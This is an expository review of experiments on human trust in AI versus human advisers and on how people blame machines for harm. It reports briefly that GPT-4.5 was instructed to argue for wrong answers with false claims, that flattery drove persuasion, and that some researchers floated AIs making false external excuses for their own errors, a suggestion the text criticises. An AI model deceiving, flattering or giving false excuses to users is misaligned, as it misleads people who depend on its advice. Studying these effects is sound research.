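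Overconfidence in oneself, the other main rival explanation, can sway people's choice once they no longer have more confidence in the model than in themselves, but it doesn't explain why that difference disappears. In the second student experiment, one group earned money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth instead of having to meet a stricter standard. The easier target raised participants' confidence in their own forecasts from 2.67 to 3.20 and left their confidence in the model almost unchanged, and fewer of them chose the model. People were also more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves. Yet control participants in the first experiment had more confidence in the model than in themselves, 3.04 against 2.70. Overconfidence also can't explain the last experiment, where participants couldn't choose their own forecasts.

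Expertise may make people pay closer attention to an AI's results rather than make them more overconfident. *Training and AI Aversion*, an abstract of research on a prediction task, reports that trained experts accepted AI advice slightly more than a control group with equal experience. They also reduced their reliance on the advice more after seeing the AI underperform, and relied on it more after it outperformed them. Han and Ko found something similar among people with high financial literacy, whose trust fell further after an error and recovered more strongly after an explanation.

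### The same mistake from an AI and a person

The experiment by Kox and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison because the two partners behaved alike. Each of 44 students went on two virtual military missions with a guide who was supposed to detect explosives. The guide was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled both guides, but the students knew this only about the soldier. On each mission, the guide first steered the student safely past an explosive and later led them towards one that blew up a few metres ahead.

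Students rated the guide's ability from 1 to 5 before and after the explosion. Averaged over the two missions, the human soldier's rating fell from 4.0 to 2.35 and the robot's from 4.2 to 2.35. The researchers found no difference between the two drops. Ratings of the guide's benevolence and integrity also fell about equally for both.

This null result can't rule out much, because there were only 22 people per partner. If individual drops in trust have a standard deviation of about 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 0.27 points. The robot's true extra loss could then be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7 points, and a half-point difference would fit the data as well as no difference. The label may also have been weak, since students rated the soldier's human-likeness at only 2.7 out of 5, compared with 2.2 for the robot. Both partners relied on a sensor, so students could blame the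 equipment when the soldier missed the explosive.

Experiments on apologies, however, suggest that people reduce their reliance on advice more after an AI's mistake than after a human's. OwnYourAI's *Apologizing artificial intelligence*, a consultancy's summary of the research, describes participants taking advice from either an AI or a human expert on an objective task (estimating weight) or a subjective one (scoring attractiveness). They saw accurate advice, then a large error, and then in most conditions an apology. When the adviser erred and apologised, the weight participants gave its advice fell by 0.45 for the AI and 0.34 for the human. Their confidence in the advice did not fall significantly more for the AI than for the human.

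In the flood case, a resident whose own estimate is 2 metres below the forecast would move 90 centimetres less towards the AI's next forecast, or 68 centimetres less towards the meteorologist's. A survey of confidence could have missed this 22-centimetre difference. But a larger fall in the weight people give the AI doesn't by itself mean that they end up relying on it less than on the meteorologist. If residents had initially given the AI a weight of 0.80 and the meteorologist 0.69, both would finish at 0.35.

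The AI lost more trust on the objective task than on the subjective one. This fits the idea that errors reduce trust more when expectations are high, since people probably expect a computer to be better at estimating weight than at judging beauty. The result is some of the better evidence for that part of the perfect automation schema, but the tasks also differ in other ways. For instance, people can more easily be sure that the adviser was wrong on the objective task.

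The size of the errors also matters. In two experiments on a statistical prediction task, *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (2022) found that aversion disappeared as the AI's error became smaller or the human forecaster's became larger. If people demanded perfection, even a small error should have caused aversion. The finding is also hard to reconcile with the airline experiments, where aversion persisted although the humans' errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. This may be because the airline participants were choosing between the model and themselves, and excused their own errors more easily than they would a stranger's.

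### When the error comes, and how serious it is

Many newer experiments on AI errors have no human adviser for comparison, so they can't show whether the AI label changes people's reactions. In one such experiment by Han and Ko, 294 people received three rounds of financial advice, and a single error accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in trust (η² = 0.141), conventionally a large effect. Han and Ko argue that people should react more strongly to an AI's error than to a human adviser's, but the hypothesis they tested compares wrong advice with accurate advice. They included a human adviser only in a separate experiment, whose 189 participants at first preferred the algorithm.

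Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, varied how severe an AI's mistake was and when it happened. They asked 364 people to work with an AI classifier, either as military operators looking for security risks or as moderators protecting children on social media. Each person saw it classify 14 images. In most conditions it made one mistake, flagging something harmless as dangerous, and the mistake came first, last or at a random point. A separate group of 117 people had judged which mistakes were severe.

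Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, was lowest (2.72) when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when a minor mistake came last. The classifier was equally accurate in both cases, so its error rate can't explain the difference, but the severity of the error might. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." A security officer has good reason to be warier of a system that detects a weapon in a harmless picture than of one that makes a trivial mistake.

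Trusting the classifier less because its error came late is harder to justify. If its accuracy never changes, thirteen correct answers and one error are the same evidence in any order, so the Bayesian benchmark gives the same answer. Order should matter only to someone who thinks the system might be getting worse and so takes a late error as a warning. People may also remember the last image best. Average trust was slightly lower when the error came last (3.01) than when it came first (3.11), and some participants said that a run of correct answers had restored their trust after a bad start. Freel and colleagues cite one earlier robot study in which a failure at the end harmed trust most and another in which severe errors at the beginning did.

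The finding that severity and timing interact is fragile too. The interaction was clear in the full data (p = 0.005) but weakened to p = 0.08 when the researchers left out people who had seen no error. Comparisons with that group show how much an error lowers trust, but not when an error does the most damage. A late, severe error seemed to do more damage in the military setting, where it lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error, than on social media, where it lowered trust by 0.55. Only the military drop was significant. With about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions, that contrast could be noise, and the setting made no significant difference to trust overall.

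Every mistake in this experiment was also a false alarm. A classifier that missed a real weapon might lose trust differently, just as residents might forgive an unnecessary evacuation sooner than a failure to warn them of a flood.

### Apologies and explanations

An adviser can regain some trust through what it says after an error, and the most effective response seems to depend on whether the adviser is labelled an AI or a human. In the experiments that OwnYourAI summarises, a simple apology from the AI did not significantly restore either reliance or confidence. On the objective task, an AI that blamed something external, such as a lack of similar images in the information it had received, regained more reliance than one that admitted its own limitations. Blaming external causes also worked better for the AI than for the human expert. The researchers suggest that people think of an AI's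 competence as fixed, which is again the permanence explanation. If so, people would not expect a weakness that the AI admits to change.

An earlier experiment found a similar pattern without a human adviser. In *How should intelligent agents apologize to restore trust?*, 193 people made stock-market choices with an agent that looked either human-like or machine-like. After making an error, the agent blamed either itself or something else. Machine-like agents were better at restoring trust when they blamed external causes. This suggests that how people picture the adviser matters, as well as the fact that it is an AI.

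The reason an adviser gives can matter more than whether it is a machine. On one mission in the experiment by Kox and colleagues, the guide explained that its sensor had been too weak, and its average benevolence rating then rose from 3.1 to 3.8. On the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route despite the danger, and the rating then fell from 3.2 to 2.7. Ratings changed in nearly the same way whether the guide was a soldier or a robot. Students seem to have forgiven the guide more readily when it couldn't protect them than when it had decided not to.

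People's preferences among apologies are less informative, because someone can like an apology and still not follow the chatbot's next piece of advice. The 162 participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared chatbot apologies for several kinds of error and generally preferred ones that explained what had gone wrong. After biased answers, they preferred an apology that acknowledged the emotional impact, and after fabricated answers, they had no clear preference.

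More trust isn't always better. Han and Ko found evidence that an explanation after an error could raise trust above its level before the error, although an explanation doesn't make the next forecast more accurate. OwnYourAI reports that the apology researchers think it may sometimes be acceptable for an AI to blame external causes when the fault is its own, for example to keep people calm while they use a navigation aid in a dangerous situation. But someone in danger needs to know whether the aid is broken, and a false excuse could lead her to trust it again and follow its next wrong direction.

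## Extra trust in AI advice when mistakes are not visible

Until people see an AI's results, they often rely on its advice more than on the same advice from a person, which is called algorithm appreciation. People often never learn whether advice was right, or learn only years later, as when a town asks how high to build its levee for the floods of 2070. There is a hint of algorithm appreciation even in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues that gave algorithm aversion its name. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in those experiments who had seen no forecasts either preferred the model to the human or were indifferent.

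### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues ran six experiments. In the airline experiment, most people chose an algorithm over another participant. In the other five, the researchers gave people identical advice and changed only its stated source. In one of these, 202 people guessed the weight of a man in a photograph. They then read an estimate of 163 pounds, attributed to either an algorithm or the participants in an earlier study, and guessed again. The man weighed 164 pounds. The estimate was the average guess of 415 people, and averaging is a simple algorithm, so both descriptions were true.

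Participants gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from people. At those weights, someone who first guessed 143 pounds and then saw advice 20 pounds higher would raise the guess by 9 pounds if they thought the advice came from an algorithm and by 6 if they thought it came from people. The pattern was similar when participants predicted where songs would rank on the Billboard chart and how a stranger would rate a possible date.

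| Task | Participants | Weight on advice from people | Weight on advice from an algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a man in a photograph | 202 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Chart position of songs | 215 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| The same photograph, with one other participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.35 | 0.50 |

These gaps are roughly as large as the difference between a good adviser and a poor one. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, which pools 129 datasets, reports that people move their estimates 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggests low quality and 48 percent when it suggests high quality. Participants seem to have taken the word "algorithm" as a sign of quality. In the first photograph experiment, their confidence in their own estimates also rose more after the algorithm's advice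 (8.6 points out of 100) than after the people's (4.5 points).

Logg and colleagues showed 119 researchers in the field the materials from the romantic attraction experiment and offered a bonus for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's advice, but participants had given it 0.12 less.

The human advisers in these experiments were mostly ordinary participants, and Logg and colleagues accept that people might prefer a human expert to both the algorithm and these advisers. For example, someone who would choose an algorithm's weather forecast over her neighbours' average guess might still prefer a meteorologist's forecast to either.

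### Rival opinions and professional forecasters

People still favored the algorithm when they compared the two advisers directly. When 52 people could choose whose advice to see about the photograph, 39 picked the algorithm. The preference for the algorithm weakened when people could use their own judgment instead, as the airline experiment showed.

The extra trust in algorithms also disappeared among professionals. Logg and colleagues compared 301 people recruited online with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts for their jobs. In addition to the photograph task, both groups estimated the chances of three events, such as Britain formally starting its exit from the European Union before July 2017. The online group gave more weight to the algorithm's advice. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, so they seemed to discount advice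 in general more than algorithms in particular.

Logg and colleagues conclude that this made the professionals less accurate, because their forecasts were worse than the online group's when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The evidence for this conclusion is weak. They used Brier scores, which measure a forecast's squared error and run from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42 on the three events, an average of 0.68. Someone who answered "50 percent" every time would have scored 0.50. Ignoring the advice could therefore have been a good policy on these questions, and the professionals may have done worse because their own forecasts were poor.

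### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Participants in those experiments saw a number with a label on it. A chatbot's answer can also come with supporting arguments, and people who use a chatbot repeatedly have a chance to notice if it is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people do notice.

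Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer, using false claims if necessary. For different participants, it argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth it always disagreed, and the researchers measured how often people switched to its answer. This measures reliance, despite the word "trust" in the title.

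The experiments differed in whether participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and in how sure they had been about the final question.

| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: participant unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: participant confident and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
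| 3: participant confident and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4: participant confident, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: participant confident, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

People who received feedback relied on the AI far more if it had been right, but its record made no significant difference when people received no feedback. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89 percent of people who were unsure of their answer and 48 percent of people who were confident and correct. The third experiment is the strongest evidence that feedback made the difference, because the researchers randomly chose which of its 420 participants received feedback.

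People without feedback noticed some of the falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, they switched to the adviser's answer in 83 percent of disagreements if it was always right and 53 percent if it was always wrong. At the end, they also estimated that the always-wrong adviser had made more errors. Yet on the final question they followed it as often as others followed the always-right one. Perhaps they were sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was bad.

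Even with feedback, 61 percent of unsure participants followed an adviser that had been wrong every time. If they had picked randomly in proportion to their doubts, about 40 percent would have switched. These participants rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so they again relied on it more than they trusted it. On a two-option question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because people can choose the other answer.

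The 67 percent figure from the third experiment is harder to judge. The adviser was always wrong on the final question, so everyone who followed it gave up a correct answer, which is usually scored as overreliance. But these participants had just seen the adviser proved right on two questions that they had answered confidently and incorrectly. Across the experiments, 45 percent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. Someone who knew all this could reasonably defer to the adviser, and calling that foolish because the adviser then turned out to be wrong would be outcome bias.

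### Does trust only go down?

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high, and that people mainly lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, when the AI adviser disagreed with people in the first conversation, 83 percent switched to its answer. By the final question, the adviser that was always right persuaded 90 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

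The same experiments also suggest that good feedback can raise reliance. In the third experiment, an always-right adviser persuaded 38 percent of people who got no feedback and 67 percent of those who did. With about 50 people in each group, that 29-point difference is roughly three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. Feedback lowered the figure for the always-wrong adviser by 27 points. The 83 percent starting point was also too high for a fair comparison, because the adviser was defending a true answer in most of the first conversations but in only half of the final ones. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations with an equal share of true answers, reliance on the AI rose from 74 to 90 percent (p = 0.041).

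The sizes of these effects probably depend on the questions. The researchers chose hard ones, and students in a preliminary test got only 47 percent right, slightly worse than guessing. Nobody earned money for accuracy. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology students at one American university, and everyone used the adviser for only one session. People who use an assistant for months on work they understand may spot its errors sooner.

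Knowledge of the subject may help less than one would expect, though. Students who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability answered more accurately at the start but were no harder to persuade. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. The national security professionals, by contrast, resisted advice, perhaps because they were shown only a number, while the students were given a fluent argument.

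People also didn't learn from feedback why the adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, participants with an always-wrong adviser rated honest errors (5.7 out of 7) about as likely as the true explanation, that someone had instructed the adviser to mislead them (5.9). Similarly, a town could learn that its forecasting software was unreliable without learning whether it needed better gauges or a different supplier.

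### AI advisers compared with human ones

In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and made some of them advisers, while others talked to a newer model, GPT-5. Across all five conversations, including those where the adviser agreed with them, people settled on the AI's answer 83 percent of the time and the human adviser's 65 percent.

The AI also gained more from a good record. After four correct answers, it persuaded 39 percentage points more people than the human adviser did, but after a mixed record only 10 points more. The asymmetry, calculated as before, is 10 − 39 = −29 points. The permanence explanation may apply to success as well as failure, with people expecting a machine to keep performing as it has so far but a person's performance to vary. At the end, participants estimated that always-right human and AI advisers had made errors about equally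 often, but they rated the AI as more reliable (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the human).

The AI and human advisers gave different advice, so this asymmetry is not a label effect. The AI's messages were about four times as long. Human advisers made false statements in 35 percent of the conversations where they defended a true answer, compared with about 5 percent for the AI. A person who defends a true answer with a false claim, such as that helium lets a balloon defy gravity, may gain little when the answer turns out to be right.

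The researchers also didn't tell participants which kind of adviser they had. Almost everyone with an AI adviser guessed correctly, but 53 percent of people with a human adviser thought it was an AI. People in this second group were about equally likely to adopt the adviser's answer whether they thought it was an AI (51 percent) or not (47 percent). This comparison comes closer to isolating the belief that an adviser is an AI, and it shows no clear effect. However, it is a weak test because it could easily miss a difference of 10 points, and because people may have based their guess on how persuasive the adviser was.

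The third experiment also suggests that argument matters more than the AI label. Some participants saw only a one-line message in which "the LLM Assistant" (a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot) stated the answer. These messages persuaded 17 percent of people, while full conversations persuaded 42 percent. In the conversations, early flattery was the best predictor of persuasion.

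Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked participants to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased the share of people choosing it by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced that share by almost 30 points. Human advisers with an incentive to promote a fund had a significantly smaller effect. The chatbot was just as persuasive when participants read that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

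### Do aversion and appreciation conflict?

Aversion and appreciation can both occur without conflict if the people or the conditions differ. Researchers have looked for the conditions under which each occurs in several meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments. They report Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If individual ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a *d* of 0.25 is a difference of 5 points. Positive values here mean that people preferred the AI.

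*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* combines 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. It proposes that people prefer an AI only if they think it is more capable than a human at the task and they see no need for treatment tailored to the individual. The effect size *d* is 0.27 where both conditions hold and averages −0.50 elsewhere. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives sales forecasts and dating paintings as examples of tasks where people prefer the AI. They prefer a human for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even though AI does both at least as well, because they want somebody to consider their own case. People may also disagree about how personal a task is, as when a recruiter considers sorting applications impersonal but the applicants consider it very personal.

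These two conditions explain averages better than they predict single studies. For contexts that meet both, the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives an 80 percent prediction interval from −0.14 to 0.67, even after the researchers removed eight outliers, so a new study in such a context could easily find mild aversion. The capability ratings also came from coders, so they don't show what the participants in each study believed. The romantic attraction experiment fits the theory poorly, because people relied more on the algorithm even though few tasks seem more personal. However, they were predicting a stranger's taste, and might have been more reluctant if the date had been their own.

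The other large meta-analysis, *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025), finds a smaller aversion that is fading. It covers 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people over two decades of consumer research. The average *d* is −0.21, but the aversion has come close to zero in the most recent years, especially in judgments of how competent the AI is. The aversion also shrinks as experiments become more realistic, so part of it may come from artificial laboratory tasks. Responses were more negative in transport and public safety, which would include flood warnings, than in business.

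The two meta-analyses disagree about robots. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* found that people appreciated robots more than intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that people responded most negatively to robots. The meta-analyses may disagree because they included different studies, and the disagreement is a reason not to put much weight on either result.

A third meta-analysis separates people who must decide whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluate it. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* reports that decision-makers generally preferred human advice and bystanders showed no significant preference. The bystander result matches Antoniou's experiment, whose participants evaluated answers and did not favour human ones. But when Logg and colleagues asked people to act on advice, in most cases with prizes for accuracy,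 participants favoured AI advice. Personal relevance may explain the difference. In the meta-analysis, the preference for human advice was weaker when a decision felt distant from people's own lives, as a song's chart position is for most people.

### Does visible feedback explain the switch?

Logg and colleagues attribute the difference between their findings and those of Dietvorst and colleagues to feedback. Their participants saw no results, while the people who avoided the model in the Dietvorst studies had seen it make mistakes. If this is the whole explanation, people should rely more on an AI than on a person until they see the AI make a mistake, and less afterwards.

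Several results fit at least part of the idea that people give AI advice extra trust when its mistakes are not visible. In the apology experiments that OwnYourAI summarises, people reduced the weight they gave an adviser more after an AI's error than after a human's. In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI's large advantage over human advisers shrank when feedback revealed a mixed record. But people who had seen the AI get two of four questions wrong still followed it at least as often as they followed human advisers with the same record.

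In the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, correct answers raised reliance and wrong ones lowered it. "Feedback" is therefore too broad an explanation, because the effect depends on what people see, probably compared with what they expected. In the larger airline experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people overestimated the model so much that seeing its real results would lower their opinion of it. Participants with an always-right chatbot had no such disappointment. This version of the hypothesis also fits the capability condition in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, because a visible failure can change people's minds about whether the AI is better than a human. The meta-analysis cannot confirm this because it did not test feedback as a study characteristic.

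No experiment described so far tests the hypothesis directly. A direct test would give participants identical advice under both labels and show results to a random half of each group. Logg and colleagues varied the label but showed no results. Jones and colleagues varied feedback in one experiment and the kind of adviser in another, but neither experiment varied the label while keeping the advice the same.

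Some findings would remain unexplained even if such a test succeeded. Logg and colleagues cite an older experiment on logic problems in which people kept agreeing more with a computer than with a human after seeing the computer err. Feedback also can't explain why the national security professionals discounted advice without seeing any results, or why some patients prefer a human doctor to an AI they have never seen make a mistake.

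## Blame for harm caused by an AI or by a person

*How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) argues that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. This is the best-known claim about how people react to harm caused by an AI. If it is right, people should blame forecasting software for a false flood alarm more than they would blame a meteorologist who meant well.

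### Judging people by intentions and machines by outcomes

Hidalgo and colleagues gave 5,904 Americans short stories about harmful, unfair or offensive acts. Each story had one version about a person and another about a machine, and participants read one at random. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo, 2022) reports that there were over 80 of these experiments. In one, a tsunami is approaching a town of 10,000. The agent can save half the town for certain or try to evacuate everyone, with a 50 percent chance of success. The agent tries to save everyone and fails. If a failed evacuation saves nobody, both options save 5,000 people on average, so trying to save everyone was not an obvious mistake. Participants judged the decision more harshly when a machine made it.

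Participants rated how harmful and how intentional each act was, from 0 to 1. They also rated its wrongness from 0 (extremely right) to 1 (extremely wrong), with 0.5 as neutral. The researchers then used more than 27,000 responses to fit an equation for wrongness $W$ from harm $H$ and intention $I$, once for machines and once for people:

$$W = c + b_1 H + b_2 I + b_3 HI$$

| | Harm ($b_1$) | Intention ($b_2$) | Harm × intention ($b_3$) |
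|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Person | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

Going from no harm to extreme harm adds $b_1 + b_3 I$ to the wrongness rating. In an accident, where intention $I$ is perhaps 0.1, the increase is 0.38 for a machine and 0.23 for a person, so the equation predicts harsher judgment of machines.

In cases of bias, such as an admissions officer who marks down minority applicants, people judged humans more harshly than machines, mostly because they rated the humans' actions as more intentional. People tended to see a human act as either clearly deliberate or clearly accidental, and put machines somewhere in between. They assumed that the biased officer meant it, but they excused a driver who swerved to avoid a falling tree more fully than a self-driving car that did the same. In the equation, extreme harm adds 0.64 for a person and 0.62 for a machine when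 both have an intention rating of 0.9. If the machine's rating is 0.6 instead, extreme harm adds 0.53.

Perceived harm was the main predictor of wrongness for both humans and machines. Harm alone explained over 40 percent of the variation in each case, and adding intention brought the total to 48 percent for humans and 43 percent for machines. In the fitted equation, making an extremely harmful act fully intentional adds 0.35 to its wrongness for a person and 0.14 for a machine, so intention counts less than half as much for a machine. Hidalgo therefore overstates the difference when he writes, in Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, that intent is irrelevant when people judge machines.

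"Outcome" here also means how harmful participants thought the act was, and the same participants rated its wrongness, so those who disapproved of an act may have rated it more harmful for that reason. Hidalgo and colleagues admit that their model needs a "heroic assumption", because the human or machine label changes the harm and intention ratings as well as the wrongness ratings. The stories also differ in more than intention. The accidents mostly involve physical injury and the bias cases involve unfairness, so people may be more alarmed by machines that injure and by humans who discriminate. A better test would keep the story the same and vary what the agent knew and what happened.

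### A polluting fertilizer

In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) had 513 Americans each read one of 12 versions of a story. In the story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis is an employee, a company working for the farm, or a robot that can make its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. Then either a dry season leaves many local people seriously ill, or heavy rain dilutes the fertilizer and nobody falls ill. Participants rated how wrong the action was and how much blame Jarvis deserved, both from 1 to 7.

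The effect sizes below are partial η² values. Partial η² is the share of variation that a factor accounts for, leaving out variation explained by the other factors. By convention, 0.01 is small and 0.14 is large.

| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Person, company or robot | 0.001 | 0.038 |
| Knew or didn't know | 0.189 | 0.219 |
| Harm or luck | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| Agent × knowledge | 0.002 | 0.011 |
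| Agent × outcome | 0.025 | 0.040 |

Jarvis's knowledge affected blame far more than the kind of agent Jarvis was. Knowledge mattered about as much for the robot as for the other agents, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people judge machines by outcomes.

When people fell ill, participants blamed the robot less than the employee or the company. More surprisingly, they blamed a robot that knew of the danger less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented the illness (p = 0.047). The pattern was similar for a robot that didn't know (p = 0.078). Stuart and Kneer call this the inverse outcome effect. Participants showed the usual outcome bias toward the employee and the company, blaming them more after harm, at least when the employee and the company didn't know about the pollution.

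Hidalgo and colleagues would expect people to judge machines most harshly for accidents, such as when a robot unknowingly makes people ill. Part of the conflict may come from different measures, since Hidalgo and colleagues asked about wrongness and the inverse effect concerns blame. But the measures can't explain all of it. In an experiment by Hong, cited by Stuart and Kneer, people blamed AI drivers more than human drivers for the same accidents, and the gap grew with the amount of harm.

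Other studies of car crashes also conflict. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) describes one experiment in which people held an autonomous vehicle less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe crash, and another in which they judged the automated crash more harshly. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites a similar pair of results and attributes the difference to what the experimenters compared. People blamed the automated driver less than the human when the two shared a car and both made a mistake, but they blamed automated drivers more when other experimenters compared them with human drivers across several situations.

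### Why would harm reduce blame?

Stuart and Kneer suggest that when people fall ill, participants want a human to answer for it, and they hold back from blaming the robot because doing so might let that human off. If nobody falls ill, they have no need to look for a culprit and can blame the robot freely. Participants also attributed less knowledge of the pollution to the robot than to the employee when people fell ill (p = 0.027), but not when nobody did, which fits the idea that they were playing down the robot's guilt.

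This explanation has several problems. Stuart and Kneer didn't ask participants whom else they blamed, so they couldn't tell whether anyone was looking for a human to blame. Blame also isn't a fixed quantity, so a participant could have given both the robot and its owner a 7. Finally, the explanation predicts equal blame for robots and people when nobody falls ill, but even then participants blamed the robot that knew about the pollution somewhat less than the employee.

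The effect may not be real. It was barely significant for the robot that knew and not significant for the one that didn't. It also did not recur when Kneer and Stuart (2021), in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots*, used the same farm with a robot that knew of a 20 percent risk of pollution. All 347 participants judged a robot, compared with 181 in the first experiment, and the outcome made no significant difference to how much they blamed it (p = 0.418). This time participants also judged the farming company, and they blamed it slightly more after harm (p = 0.057). That is a hint that people look for someone else to blame, but blame for the robot did not drop.

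In an earlier version of their paper, Stuart and Kneer offer two other explanations. The first is that people blame to teach. They blame a lucky robot so that it will be more careful, but once there are victims, they would rather teach the humans behind it. The second is that people blame to make an example of someone, and switching off a guilty robot in public doesn't deter other robots. Neither explains why people would stop teaching the robot when its mistake is most serious.

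Research on human accidents suggests a simpler explanation for part of the result. Nobes and colleagues (2023) found that a bad outcome increases blame for an accident mainly because people infer that the person was negligent. If people don't think of robots as careful or careless, they wouldn't infer negligence from harm, so they wouldn't have that reason to blame a robot more. This would explain why blame for the robot didn't rise, but not why it fell.

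If the inverse effect is real, it could matter for training. Stuart and Kneer point out that some AI systems will learn from what people say to them, including blame. A system that receives less blame when its risky choices hurt people could learn to prefer those choices.

### The capacity to plan and the capacity to feel

People may judge machines differently from humans because they think machines have different minds. Psychologists often divide the perceived mind into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel pain, fear and so on. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo had 625 British participants read about "Alice", who was either a person or one of four machines, which covered each combination of high or low agency and high or low experience. The participants then judged Alice in nine stories, most of them from the earlier book, including the tsunami and the falling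 tree.

The researchers fitted the same kind of equation as before. The table shows how much harm adds to the wrongness rating when intention is at its median in this study (0.2), and how much intention adds when harm is at its median (0.4).

| Alice | Effect of harm | Effect of intention |
|---|---|---|
| Machine with low agency | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Machine with high agency | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Person | 0.25 | 0.46 |

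Based on these figures, people judge a machine more like a person if it can plan, giving less weight to harm and more to intention. Zhang, Conway and Hidalgo conclude that agency, not experience, has this effect.

The evidence is better for harm than for intention. To get these figures, the researchers kept only the terms that were significant in both versions of their model. One dropped term reduces the effect of intention for high-agency machines by 0.12, and restoring it almost exactly cancels the increase at the median level of harm (0.31 × 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.004). The smaller effect of harm appears in both versions. The results for experience are also less clear than the conclusion suggests, because its estimated influence on the effect of harm was positive in one version and negative in the other.

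Kneer and Stuart found a similar pattern when they compared three versions of the fertilizer robot. The simplest had concepts such as "potato" and "dollar" but not "pollution" or "human health". The second had all of these concepts, could hold a conversation and could work out what people think and feel. The third also had something like emotions and learned "distress", for instance, from having a low battery. Participants blamed the simplest robot much less than the other two (partial η² = 0.131) and were much less likely to say that it knew it was putting people at risk (partial η² = 0.347). Adding the emotion-like states made no significant difference.

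Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a robot once it can understand other minds. But the second robot gained several abilities at once, and any of them could explain the blame. The story about the simplest robot is also close to contradictory, because the robot is aware of a 20 percent chance of pollution but has no concept of pollution. Participants may have resolved this by deciding that the robot didn't really know about the risk.

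Perceived mind also affects whether people want a machine to decide at all. Across nine studies, *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) found that people object to machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and war, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. A company that advertises its software as thoughtful may therefore meet less resistance when selling it, and people may also blame the software more when something goes wrong. The company might welcome both effects. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024), a study of how perceiving a mind in AI increases blame of it, notes that an AI is a convenient target because it doesn't bear the consequences of being blamed.

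### Moral dilemmas

Luck decides whether anyone is hurt in the fertilizer story, but in a moral dilemma the reader knows what each choice will lead to. In the trolley dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked 195 students to judge a railway worker or an AI program that either did or didn't divert the trolley, using four 100-point scales.

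| Rating | Person | AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61.7 | 53.1 | 0.033 |
| Blame | 31.6 | 44.0 | 0.001 |
| Permissibility | 60.6 | 58.0 | 0.518 |
| Wrongness | 44.3 | 48.9 | 0.268 |

The students thought the AI less moral and blamed it more, but didn't find its choice significantly less permissible or more wrong. This may be because whether a choice is permissible depends on the rules for such situations, while blame also depends on who chose and why. A student could think that diverting the trolley is allowed and still dislike the idea of a program doing it.

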